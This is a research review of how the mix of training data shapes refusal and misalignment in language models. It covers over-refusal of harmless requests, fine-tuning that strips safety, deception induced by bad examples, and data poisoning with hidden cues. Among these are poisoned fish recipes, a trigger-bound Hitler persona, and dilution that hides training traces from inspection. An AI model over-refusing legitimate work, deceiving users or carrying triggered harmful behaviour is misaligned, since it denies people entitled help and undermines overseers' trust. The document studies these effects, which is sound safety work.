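The researchers started with two Llama models that already refused most harmful requests, and collected reworded versions that each model sometimes answered. They trained one version of each model on the half it failed on most often and another on a random half, using safe replies the model itself had written. They then repeated the training with the same harmful requests in the same order, but followed each one with a harmless request in a similar style and a helpful answer. The results for the 8-billion-weight model were as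 follows.

| Training data | Reworded harmful requests answered | Harmless requests in a similar style refused | Plain harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest harmful requests | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random harmful requests | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest, mixed one to one with harmless | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random, mixed one to one with harmless | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

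Adding the harmless requests greatly reduced over-refusal but lowered safety by three to five percentage points. The smaller model, with 3 billion weights, followed the same pattern but still refused more than half of the harmless requests in the similar style. A control version of the larger model, trained only on plain harmless requests, refused such requests about as often as before. This shows that the harmful examples caused the over-refusal, rather than further training in general.

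Gupta and colleagues argue that the harmless requests have to resemble the harmful ones, because models rarely make mistakes on plain requests. But they did not test a mix of harmful and plain harmless requests, which might also have reduced over-refusal.

*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison. The researchers wanted a model to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same subjects. For example, the model should explain the Australian Border Force's role in the country's 2020 refugee policy, but refuse to argue that the force acted maliciously and deserves condemnation.

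They first trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, only on refusals of about 40,000 requests for political manipulation. Its refusal rate on new requests of this kind rose from 9% to 85%. The training also affected requests unrelated to politics. Unsafe answers on three general safety tests fell from 26% to 0.1%, but the model refused 74% of the harmless requests in *XSTest*, up from 2%.

In a separate comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 harmless counterparts of the political requests to a training set with over 32,000 refusals. They tested the models on 1,539 new pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless request about the same subject. Wrongful refusals fell from 33% to 4%, while correct refusals fell only from 92% to 88%. The refusals outnumbered the harmless counterparts by more than six to one, so the model did not need equal numbers to learn to tell harmful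 requests from harmless ones. But the researchers had not fully checked whether any test requests closely resembled training requests.

Another comparison shows how far this lesson carried over. They trained two models to refuse political manipulation, and included about 5,000 general requests with helpful answers. They then trained new versions with 5,000 helpfully answered political requests added.

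| Model | Counterparts added? | Harmless political requests refused | Harmless *XSTest* requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 53.0% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | No | 82.0% | 18.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes | 28.7% | 19.2% |

The harmless counterparts made a large difference on requests near the political boundary but none on alarmingly worded requests about other subjects. These exceptions shared a cue, and both models seem to have learned a second rule that applied only to political subjects. Refusal spread from politics to other topics much more readily than permission to answer did. However, the two kinds of training also differed, because López-Ávila and colleagues trained the models to reproduce the refusals but used the harmless requests to keep the models' answers close to what they had been.

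To reduce over-refusal triggered by alarming words, they created another 11,955 harmless requests of 18 types, including words with two meanings and violent verbs with harmless targets. Training on these reduced over-refusal on *XSTest*. But many of the types are also categories in that test, so the models may have learned a separate rule for each type instead of a general rule about harm.

It is unclear how many harmful requests a model needs for each harmless lookalike. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes training a small Qwen model to separate its internal representations of the two. With the number of lookalikes fixed at 250, two or three harmful requests per lookalike worked better than one or five. According to the paper, the model had too few harmful requests to learn the difference at one to one, and at five to one they dominated the training. But the number of harmful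 requests rose from 250 to 1,250 along with the ratio, so either could have affected the results. The best ratio for this kind of training also might not apply to models that learn from written replies.

### The same mix with different replies

Two training sets with the same number of refusals can have very different effects on a model. Kim and Kim kept the same requests in every training set and changed only how the refusals were written. After training, Llama-3.1-8B properly answered the following shares of the harmless requests in *XSTest*.

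| How the refusals were written | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|
| Stock apology first, then reasons | 39% |
| Reasons first, then the apology | 60% |
| Reasons only | 71% |
| Reasons only, naming the specific act requested | 80% |

None of these versions complied with more than 6% of the harmful requests in either safety test. Kim and Kim conclude that a stock apology leads the model to associate refusal with surface features of a request. Reasons that name the act, such as counterfeiting money, give the model more information about why the request was harmful. Changing the replies had a larger effect here than many of the ratio changes described above.

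Over-refusal also depends on the helpful replies in the training mix. López-Ávila and colleagues trained models on nearly the same general requests with two sets of answers, one from an outside dataset and one written by the model itself. In one comparison, over-refusal on *XSTest* was 15% with the outside answers and 5% with the model's own, though the model trained on its own answers was somewhat less safe. The researchers had also checked that the model's own answers were not refusals, and this check might explain part of the difference.

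In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found an even larger effect from the choice of safety data. They fine-tuned three models on seven ordinary tasks, such as math problems and translation. This kind of training can weaken a model's refusals even if the data contains nothing harmful. They then repeated the training with one safety example for every 100 task examples, about 70 to 100 in all. The safety examples in each run came from one of two public datasets, Aegis or BeaverTails. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that each model answered unsafely.

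| Training data | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| Task and random examples from Aegis | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Task and random examples from BeaverTails | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| Task and BeaverTails refusals, balanced by topic | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
| Task and examples from BeaverTails chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |

At the same ratio, one dataset made the models safer and the other, BeaverTails, made them much more dangerous. BeaverTails contains some harmful requests with compliant answers, including one about slipping an insect into someone's food. These are exceptions to the rule the safety data was supposed to teach. Selecting only refusals prevented most of the damage, so the exceptions probably caused much of it. Even then, the Llama and Qwen models were less safe than with no safety data.

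DataRx, the researchers' own selection method, also uses only refusals. It ranks them by how much more strongly each one signals refusal than the model's existing reply to the same request, so it prioritizes requests that the model would otherwise answer.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of safety data while training the three models on math problems. Safer models generally refused harmless requests more often. A small amount of Aegis data greatly reduced unsafe answers, but adding more sometimes increased them again, possibly because the examples covered too few kinds of harm. The models became less safe as the share of random BeaverTails examples rose. More safety data can therefore make a model more or less safe, depending on how much of the data follows the rule.

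### Adding examples that contradict the refusals

Experiments that deliberately include harmful requests with harmful answers in the training data give the most direct evidence on exceptions. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (Ham, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when a company lets customers fine-tune its model on their own data and some of that data is harmful.

In the standard setup, the researchers first trained Llama 3 on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless ones with helpful answers. They then trained it on 1,000 customer examples, which were math problems and a varying number of harmful requests with harmful answers. They also repeated this procedure with only 1,000 safety-training examples, and tried training on those 1,000 and the customer data together. They measured the share of harmful answers to 1,000 new requests.

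| Contrary examples in the customer data | 10,000 safety-training examples first | 1,000 safety-training examples first | 1,000 safety-training examples at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2% | 4.9% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 16.2% | 48.1% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 57.3% | 78.2% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 71.3% | 79.8% | 15.7% |

In the standard setup, harmful answers increased gradually, most steeply between 10% and 30%. The model was already giving many more harmful answers at 10%, and they kept increasing after 30%, so it did not simply switch from refusing to complying. With only four shares tested, a sudden jump between 10% and 30% is still possible. Repeated runs gave nearly identical scores, so the intermediate figures are not averages of runs that kept the rule and runs that lost it.

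The last two columns compare models that trained on the same numbers of each kind of example. At 50%, the model gave harmful answers 80% of the time when safety training came first and 16% when it trained on everything together. The order of training thus made a far larger difference than many changes in the share of exceptions. Ham and colleagues tested math ability in this comparison but not over-refusal, so the safer models may also have refused more harmless requests.

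The number of contrary examples matters separately from their share. In another experiment, Ham and colleagues kept the share at 10% and increased the amount of customer data.

| Customer examples | Contrary examples | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 16.2% |
| 1,500 | 150 | 38.7% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 55.7% |
| 2,500 | 250 | 63.2% |

Two hundred contrary examples in a set where they made up 10% weakened refusals about as much as 300 in a set where they made up 30%. The larger sets also involved more training after the safety stage, which might have weakened refusals on its own. Even so, a company could not have limited the effect of harmful examples by capping them at a fixed percentage of customer data.

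These exceptions all taught the model to comply with harmful requests, so they resemble the consistent false rule in Krestnikov's experiments more than the random errors in the arithmetic networks.

### Counting requests

Applying the Tolerance Principle to refusal would require knowing N, the number of distinct requests the rule covers, and e, the number of exceptions among them. If the rule is to refuse harmful requests, the exceptions are harmful requests that get an answer in the training data. Under the principle, a rule covering 10,000 harmful requests could have at most about 1,086 exceptions and still be learned.

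This assumes that each request is a separate type. Verbs are easy to count because a dictionary lists them, but there is no such list of requests. Menezes and colleagues produced their 1,539 refusal examples from 465 original requests, and do not specify whether they reworded the requests or only varied the replies. The rule could tolerate 209 exceptions if each example is a type, but only 75 if all the variations on an original request count as one type.

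The choice can reverse the prediction. If the model is learning to refuse anything that looks harmful, and all 145 helpful examples in the earlier versions of its training set look harmful, then those examples are exceptions to the rule.

| What counts as a type | Refusals | Exceptions | Most exceptions allowed | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each example | 1,539 | 145 | 226 | The model over-refuses |
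| Each seed | 465 | 145 | 95 | The model does not learn this rule |

The results do not show which count is right. Two versions of the model trained on the same refusals and the same 145 helpful examples, so N and e were the same under either count. One version refused 17 of 34 harmless requests and the other refused 8, because the second trained on a much larger amount of general data.

To group requests by similarity, researchers would have to decide how similar two requests must be to count as one. When López-Ávila and colleagues generated political requests, they rejected any whose wording was too close to an earlier request on the same point. A stricter cutoff would have given a smaller N without changing what the remaining requests asked for. The relevant grouping is presumably the model's own, which may change during training.

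Examples also differ in how much a model learns from them. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, training a model on harmful requests it had previously answered made it safer than training it on requests it already refused, even though every training reply was the same sentence. Similarly, the past-tense network of Jackson and colleagues learned faster when trained on the verbs it got most wrong. Yang's formula, however, gives every type the same weight.

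The formula does poorly where the count is fairly clear. In the standard setup of Ham and colleagues, the model saw 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and up to 500 with harmful answers. The limit for 5,500 requests is 638 exceptions, so the refusal rule should have stayed productive, but the model gave harmful answers to 71% of new requests. If only the later training stage counts, then the training data contained no refusals, and the model's remaining refusals would need another explanation.

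None of these studies set out to test the formula on refusals. Such a test would need an agreed definition of a distinct request and a way to check which exceptions the model had learned. It could then vary the number of requests while keeping the share of exceptions fixed, as with verbs. If 12% of the requests were exceptions, a set of 1,000 requests would be within the formula's limit, but a set of 10,000 would exceed it.

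## Harmful or dishonest examples as part of the training set

Ham and colleagues found that a model trained to comply with some harmful requests went on to comply with others. Harmful examples can also change how a model answers ordinary questions. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws nobody had asked for. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad bad behavior that appears after training on narrow bad examples.

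Every example in that training set was bad. Developers are more likely to end up with a few bad examples among many good ones, so several groups have tested mixtures of the two. If the rule is to be helpful, honest and harmless, each bad answer is an exception, and these experiments vary the share of exceptions.

### How large a share it takes

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on wrong advice has the same effect as training on insecure code. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. The researchers then trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers that mixed right and wrong ones in different proportions, and tested it on 44 unrelated questions. With health advice, misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were subtly wrong. With programming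 answers, it appeared only when 75% were insecure, and even then it was mild.

One reason for the difference may be that insecure code produced less misalignment than bad advice even without dilution. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how they generated the data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) point to format instead. They rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The code versions produced far less misalignment, and changing the format lowered the rate by 52.5% on average.

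Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment on GPT-4o and found much higher thresholds. In finance, health and law, they saw a noticeable effect on the model's morals only when more than 75% of the training answers were wrong. With code, they saw no effect at any mixture, even when 90% of the answers were wrong. But the paper contradicts itself on the effect of 10–25% wrong answers, which it calls insignificant in one place and a tenfold increase in dangerous answers in another. The researchers also tested the models at a setting that always produces the most probable answer, so a model with a 10% chance of giving a misaligned answer to each question could look perfectly safe.

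The share of harmful or dishonest examples needed to produce misalignment depends partly on how researchers measure misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that the reported rate of misalignment changes with the questions, the model that grades the answers and the cutoff for a bad score. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of bad behavior separately, including deception and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in which behaviors had increased.

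Bad examples can also change a model internally before they change its answers. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that is strongest when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters, and named it the "toxic persona". Artificially strengthening this pattern in the original model made its answers misaligned. After training on data in which only 5% of the examples were bad, the pattern was already more active than before, although the model's answers to the 44 questions still showed no misalignment.

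### Poisoned fish recipes

Standard questions can also miss misalignment that does affect a model's answers. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and a newer OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, on recipes. Every recipe for fish or seafood included something dangerous, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, and the other recipes were safe. The dangerous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the training set.

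The researchers then asked eight questions unrelated to cooking, each in an ordinary version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea. They collected 100 answers to each. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to three of the questions after training on 20% poisoned recipes.

| Question | Ordinary version | Sea-related version |
|---|---|---|
| How to make money quickly | 0% | 4.3% (in the maritime industry) |
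| Historical figures to invite to dinner | 0% | 1.4% (a seafood dinner) |
| What to do when bored | 0% | 8.7% (on a fishing trip) |

After training on data that included poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight ordinary questions and did as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, a standard test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. But it gave more misaligned answers to sea-related questions as the share of poisoned recipes rose. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, meaning emergent misalignment that appears only when the prompt resembles the bad training data.

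The separation was less clear in GPT-4.1. The paper's main text reports no misaligned answers to ordinary questions at any share, but the results in its appendix show that GPT-4.1 gave some even at 10%. These answers became more common as the share rose.

The poisoned recipes are exceptions that share a cue, so a model can fit all the training data by giving safe recipes in general and dangerous ones for fish. For a few thousand recipes, Yang's formula would allow about 12% exceptions, so the safe rule should fail when 20% are poisoned. It survived in GPT-4o, which is expected if the fish recipes formed a separate class with its own rule. That second rule applied narrowly, but it affected more than recipes, including the model's advice to someone bored on a fishing trip. Yang's theory gives no reason to expect this broader effect.

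### Insecure code mixed with ordinary chat

In their second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed Betley's insecure code with helpful answers to everyday requests. The two kinds of examples differed in subject and format. The researchers asked the eight ordinary questions with and without an instruction to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string. This instruction made the prompt resemble a programming task.

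| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, up to 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% misaligned | Below 2.1% misaligned |
| Code-like prompt, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Code-like prompt, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Testing with the standard prompt would have made even 90% insecure code look almost harmless. With the code-like prompt, models showed misalignment after training on only 5% insecure code. For GPT-4o, whether the prompt resembled code mattered much more than the share of insecure code, since raising that share from 20% to 90% added less than three percentage points to the rate of misalignment.

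Other reminders of programming had similar effects. Embedding the question in a web application's code raised misalignment considerably, and mentioning that the user was a professional programmer raised it less. The researchers also found conditional misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open Chinese model.

These results may help explain why OpenAI's researchers saw misalignment on standard questions at 75% insecure code while Dubiński and colleagues saw almost none at 90%. The OpenAI team mixed insecure code with secure code, so nothing in a request indicated which kind of answer would follow, and the model could not confine the bad behavior to one kind of prompt. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with chat, so their model could confine it to coding requests. But the two teams used different questions and grading standards, so this comparison is only suggestive.

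### Whether the model learns two rules

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad examples can change a model's behavior both in general and in contexts like those of the examples. Ordinary chat examples work against the general change, because a model that gave harmful answers everywhere would make errors on them, but they do little against the context-specific change, because they contain no code. The result resembles two rules with a cue for choosing between them, like the arithmetic operation that divides or subtracts depending on whether a number is odd.

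Misalignment under the code-like prompt rose steadily with the share of insecure code when averaged over all eight questions, but individual questions varied. On some it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell, while on others it appeared suddenly above a certain share. On the question that offered to grant the model one wish, raising the share of insecure code sometimes made misaligned answers less common. The researchers trained six models at each of three shares to check this, and the differences were too large to be due to chance.

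They do not identify a cause. A larger share of insecure code may have two opposing effects. It would train the model more on bad behavior, but it would also leave a smaller share of chat to contrast with the code, so the model may link the bad behavior less firmly to the cue. Which effect is stronger could vary by question. A model trained mostly on code might also answer some questions with code, which graders may not count as misaligned.

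In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) tested whether models need the contrast. He trained three open models only on harmful advice. Each request included an instruction to answer between a start tag and an end tag. He then asked unrelated questions with and without this instruction. The table shows the range across the three models.

| Training data | Misaligned without the instruction | Misaligned with it |
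|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 0–1% | 12–23% |
| Bad sports advice | 1–3% | 9–26% |
| Bad financial advice | 6–16% | 21–40% |

Adding good medical advice without tags to the training set made little difference. Saxena concludes that a cue alone can confine misalignment and that mixing in good examples plays no part. But the models had already been through post-training, where they presumably saw many good answers without such tags, and this could have provided the contrast.

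A feature shared by all the harmful examples is not always enough to confine misalignment, either. Every request in Betley's original dataset was recognizably about programming, yet after training on it, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of ordinary questions, and to 65% when the prompts resembled code. Ordinary chat examples therefore seem to have helped confine misalignment in the insecure code experiments, even if they were unnecessary with Saxena's tags.

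The two contexts are also not sharply separated. When Saxena reworded the instruction about tags, misalignment in one model fell from 22% to about 10%, still far above the rate without any instruction. In another test, he trained a model to begin its answers with "it looks like a duck". Asking it to begin with "it quacks like a duck" produced more misalignment than the original phrase did.

Li and colleagues found a gradual pattern without adding any cue. Before fine-tuning, they compared a model's internal activity on each of 822 test prompts with its activity on the bad training data. The more similar a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. The researchers grouped prompts by distance and reported results from the part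 of the network that gave the best result, so the relationship for individual prompts is probably weaker. On this account, a question about fishing gets a worse answer because it is closer to the poisoned recipes, and there is no sharp boundary between the two rules.

Whether an answer counts as an exception also depends on the request. Betley and colleagues made another version of the insecure-code dataset in which users asked for insecure code for legitimate purposes, such as teaching a security course. The answers were the same, but giving them no longer broke the rule to be helpful and harmless. After training on this version, GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when Dubiński and colleagues presented the questions as material for a class. GPT-4o hardly showed this effect.

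### Adding good examples afterward

Developers can also train on good examples after the bad ones. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned from 6,000 insecure-code examples and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, the misalignment had almost disappeared. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, though that model still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The health advice seems to have reduced the spread of bad behavior to other areas more than it reduced the habit of writing insecure code.

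Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 chat examples. After the full 10,000, misaligned answers were very rare under the standard prompt and about ten times as common under the code-like prompt, though still only 0.41%. Insecure code made up more than a third of the fine-tuning examples in this experiment, yet when it made up only a fifth of a mixed training set, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers to code-like prompts were misaligned. The order of training therefore seems to matter more than the share here, as it did in Ham and colleagues' experiments, where harmful examples did much more damage when they came after safety training.

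Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust such recoveries are. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to undo the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, risky advice could misalign the model again.

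According to the paper's summary, the rapid recovery largely disappeared once the lengths matched. The detailed results support a narrower conclusion, mainly that the recovery was not permanent, because the model still recovered soon after the change. The study used only one model, but it shows that a property unrelated to harm can alter the apparent effect of good examples. Experiments that vary the share of good examples have the same weakness if good and bad answers differ in length or style.

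### Bad examples and honesty

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied answers that contradict what a model would otherwise say, as distinct from answers that are wrong because the model lacks the right one. They used a test called MASK, in which a model answers a factual question first in a neutral setting and then under pressure to answer differently. In one example, a customer asks whether a product is safe, and the model has information that it may contain harmful substances. Telling the customer that the product has no problems counts as dishonest.

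The researchers mixed wrong medical answers into an ordinary set of instructions, then tested the models' honesty on one part of MASK, with questions that were not about medicine. A 1% dose meant adding about 100 wrong answers to 10,000 ordinary examples. At this dose, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score was 25% lower than the original model's, and more than 30% lower than after training on the ordinary data alone. Llama-3.1-8B's score was only 8% lower than the original model's.

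Results on a second test, DeceptionBench, were less clear. The test compares a model's final answer with its written reasoning and with its output in neutral circumstances. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the model was deceptive.

| Wrong medical answers, relative to ordinary data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 26.9% | 21.7% |
| 0% | 25.7% | 18.9% |
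| 2% | Not reported | 22.8% |
| 5% | 21.1% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 26.0% | 26.1% |
| 20% | 23.5% | 26.3% |
| 30% | 30.6% | Not reported |
| 50% | 26.7% | Not reported |

Hu and colleagues conclude that Qwen becomes more deceptive at 2% and Llama at about 30%, but the general rise for Qwen is more convincing than either threshold. The reported percentages imply that the test has only about 180 scenarios, so Qwen's increase at 2% amounts to about seven more deceptive answers, which could easily be chance. Llama's deception rate went up and down, and at 50% it was almost the same as before fine-tuning.

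The effect was clearer when Llama trained only on severely wrong medical answers. Its deception rate was then 34.5%, compared with 22.2% after training on correct ones. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports that training data with 1–5% bad examples can cause substantial dishonesty on unrelated subjects, and that a smaller share causes less severe dishonesty. An earlier edition of that report lists Hu as an author, so this may not be independent confirmation.

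In another experiment, Hu and colleagues varied the share of biased users instead of the share of bad answers. They simulated conversations between Llama and people seeking therapy, some of whom held biased or harmful views, then trained Llama on the conversations that users rated most highly. Llama's deception rate was 27.9% with no biased users, 30.5% with 10%, 28.8% with 20%, and 36.5% when all users were biased. The differences at low shares are again too small to establish a threshold. But if biased users gave higher ratings than others, their share of the training data could be larger than their share of users.

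False answers can also share a cue, such as the question's category. The training sets in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025) contained 1,500 trivia questions in five categories, with false answers to the 300 questions in one category and correct answers to the other 1,200. The trained models gave misleading answers in that category but stayed accurate in the others, even though 300 exceeds Yang's limit of 205 exceptions for 1,500 items. The correct answers in the other categories marked exactly where false answers should stop, whereas Hu and colleagues' ordinary instructions included no correct medical answers to the same kind of question.

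A third dataset, which Dubiński and colleagues call "Obvious Lies", pairs 6,000 trivia questions with confident wrong answers. The training prompt instructed the model to answer trivia incorrectly but to be truthful and helpful about everything else. This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to keep a model from generalizing bad behavior by giving it an acceptable reason for that behavior during training.

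The instruction prevented misalignment on the eight standard questions only when it was absent from the test. The questions were not trivia, and the instruction called for truthful and helpful answers to them. Yet when the test included the instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after training on wrong answers written by another model, Qwen3-32B, and 11.6% of the time after training on wrong answers it had written itself.

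In a related experiment, including written reasoning in the training data reduced the effect further. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after training on wrong trivia answers from a model that had not reasoned in writing first. The rate fell to 3.1% when the training data included another model's reasoning, in which that model could explain that the user wanted a wrong answer. All the trivia answers were false in each case, so the share of dishonest examples cannot account for these differences.

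Dilution also affects whether a model adopts false beliefs. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), researchers trained small models on 40,000 documents that presented false claims as facts, and mixed in up to 80,000 ordinary texts. The ordinary texts weakened the models' acceptance of the claims, much more in a Llama model with one billion weights than in the others. They also made the training harder to detect from the models' internal activity, and even 4,000 of them greatly reduced the traces. Dilution can therefore hide evidence of such training without fully undoing its effect.

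### The number of bad examples

Most of these experiments changed the share and the number of bad examples together, so we can't tell which mattered. But a small number can be enough when the examples share a distinctive cue. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 whose answers matched facts about Adolf Hitler, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each of the 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. These examples made up only 3% of the data, and none was harmful by itself. When a prompt asked for the unusual format, the trained model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of its answers, according to Dubiński and colleagues. Otherwise, it behaved normally.

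*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that a roughly fixed number of planted documents can install a triggered behavior, whatever their share of the training data. Gu and colleagues, by contrast, found that models memorized almost no biographies below a certain share of the training text. The results may differ because a single response to a trigger takes much less capacity to store than facts about hundreds of thousands of people. A trigger also lets the model learn the exception without changing its behavior elsewhere, so adding ordinary documents does little to counteract it.

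The same reasoning would explain why dilution affected the two kinds of misalignment so differently. Ordinary chat directly counteracts bad answers to ordinary questions, so the ratio matters there, but it does little to counteract bad answers in a context it never covers. To weaken those, developers would need good examples that contain the cue, such as safe fish recipes or secure code. Dubiński and colleagues did not test such a mixture, and their fish dataset contained no safe fish recipes.

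## What deployed models reveal about their training mix

The researchers deliberately gave the dangerous fish recipes a shared cue. Developers can also create cues by accident, because they assemble post-training data from many separate datasets. For example, if formal language is common in a coding dataset and rare elsewhere, a model may treat it as a sign that the user wants code. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for the effects of such cues in models that companies had already released.

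One of their examples is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. When the researchers asked it "Is 5+8=13?", it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The model could evidently add, so something in the wording must have led it to contradict the user. Haiku answered no in all 20 trials of "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but in none of the 20 trials of "Is it true that 2+5=7?"

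### How the search finds misplaced behavior

To find more cases, Murray and colleagues built a search program called SURF. The user describes a behavior and when it is wrong, such as refusing a harmless request. The program also has a list of features a request might have, such as being about cars or demanding a yes-or-no answer. Each round of the search has four steps.

1. The program picks up to five features, and a language model writes a request that has all of them. It typically produces 360 requests per round.
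2. The model under test answers each request.
3. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the misplaced behavior. The program saves the requests with the highest scores so far.
4. Each feature gets a weight equal to the total score of the saved requests that contain it. The next round picks features in proportion to these weights.

A feature that appears in two saved requests with scores of 90 and 80 has a weight of 170, so the program picks it twice as often as a feature that appears in one request scored 85.

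The researchers typically ran 15 parallel searches of up to 20 rounds each, so they could try as many as 108,000 requests for each model and behavior. The table shows how many of the 75 requests finally selected led to a wrongful refusal or a wrongful rebuttal, in which the model contradicts the user without good reason.

| Model | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful rebuttals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 52% |
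| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 | 13% | 12% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 13% |
| Tülu 3 | 97% | 85% |

These percentages do not measure how often people encounter such errors in ordinary use. A figure of 100% means the search found 75 harmless requests that the model refused, possibly after discarding many thousands that it answered. Newer versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok have also come out since then.

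Comparisons between models need caution too, because the list of features came from Tülu 3's training data, which may have made that model's weaknesses easier to find. Still, the same search found 75 wrongful refusals by Sonnet 4.5 and only one by Opus 4.5, so these errors are not inevitable.

The errors were usually repeatable. Murray and colleagues took the top 45 requests from each of nine searches, reworded each request in 20 ways, and sampled 100 answers to each version. The average error rate was generally in the tens of percent, except in a search for needless mathematics. The rate fell greatly when they gave Claude models the system prompts (standing instructions) that Anthropic publishes, so users of Anthropic's own chat products may see fewer of these errors.

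Sonnet 4.5 once refused to write a routine programming function, apparently because the request mentioned vouchers and invoices. It warned that the code could give someone unauthorized access to financial data. The error resembles the over-refusal in the controlled refusal mixes, but outsiders cannot check which training examples caused it because Anthropic does not publish them.

### Three errors traced to training data

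Tülu 3 is easier to study because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which made it by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1, released all the data. Murray and colleagues wrote a second program, TURF, that starts from a bad answer and searches the 940,000 fine-tuning examples for its source.

A language model lists ten features each for every training request and reply. TURF then finds the 1,000 reply features most similar to whatever was wrong with a bad answer, and counts the features of the corresponding requests to see which are common. If the request that led to the bad answer has one of these common features, that feature is the likely trigger.

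Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code when a request unrelated to programming used formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those occurrences are in a single coding dataset. Of the 1,000 closest matches to the unwanted code, 831 came from requests with formal and elaborate wording. The relevant ratio is probably the share of coding tasks among formally worded requests, which could be high even if coding tasks were a small part of the whole mix.

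Tülu 3 also sometimes credited Ai2 with models made by other companies. Only 220 training examples, about 0.02% of the total, taught the model who had made it. They may have been almost the only fine-tuning examples about who makes AI models, in which case little else in that data would have taught Tülu 3 to name Ai2 only when asked about itself. A tiny share of the mix can therefore have a large effect on the few questions it concerns.

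The third error came from a dataset of about 11,000 examples that taught the model to push back against users. About 250 of the examples showed it rejecting questions that credited someone with the wrong invention, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" After training, Tülu 3 also denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod.

All 250 rejections followed the developers' intended rule of correcting false assumptions. But they also fit a simpler rule, which is to deny the claim whenever a question asks when someone invented something. To distinguish the two rules, the model would have needed questions in the same format about things the person really did invent.

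### Changing the mix and training again

Tracing an error to a dataset establishes only a correlation, so Murray and colleagues trained new models on different numbers of examples that rejected false inventions and examples that accepted true ones. Either removing rejections or adding acceptances made the models less likely to deny true inventions. Every model still rejected over 90% of false inventions, so the intended behavior remained. The accepted inventions had the same format as the rejected ones, so they served as counterexamples, as safe fish recipes might have in the experiments on conditional misalignment.

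Each accepted invention is an exception to the simpler rule of denying everything. With 250 rejections, Yang's formula allows 53 exceptions, so a model that followed it would abandon that rule at the 54th accepted invention. Murray and colleagues do not report a threshold, and another of their experiments suggests a gradual change.
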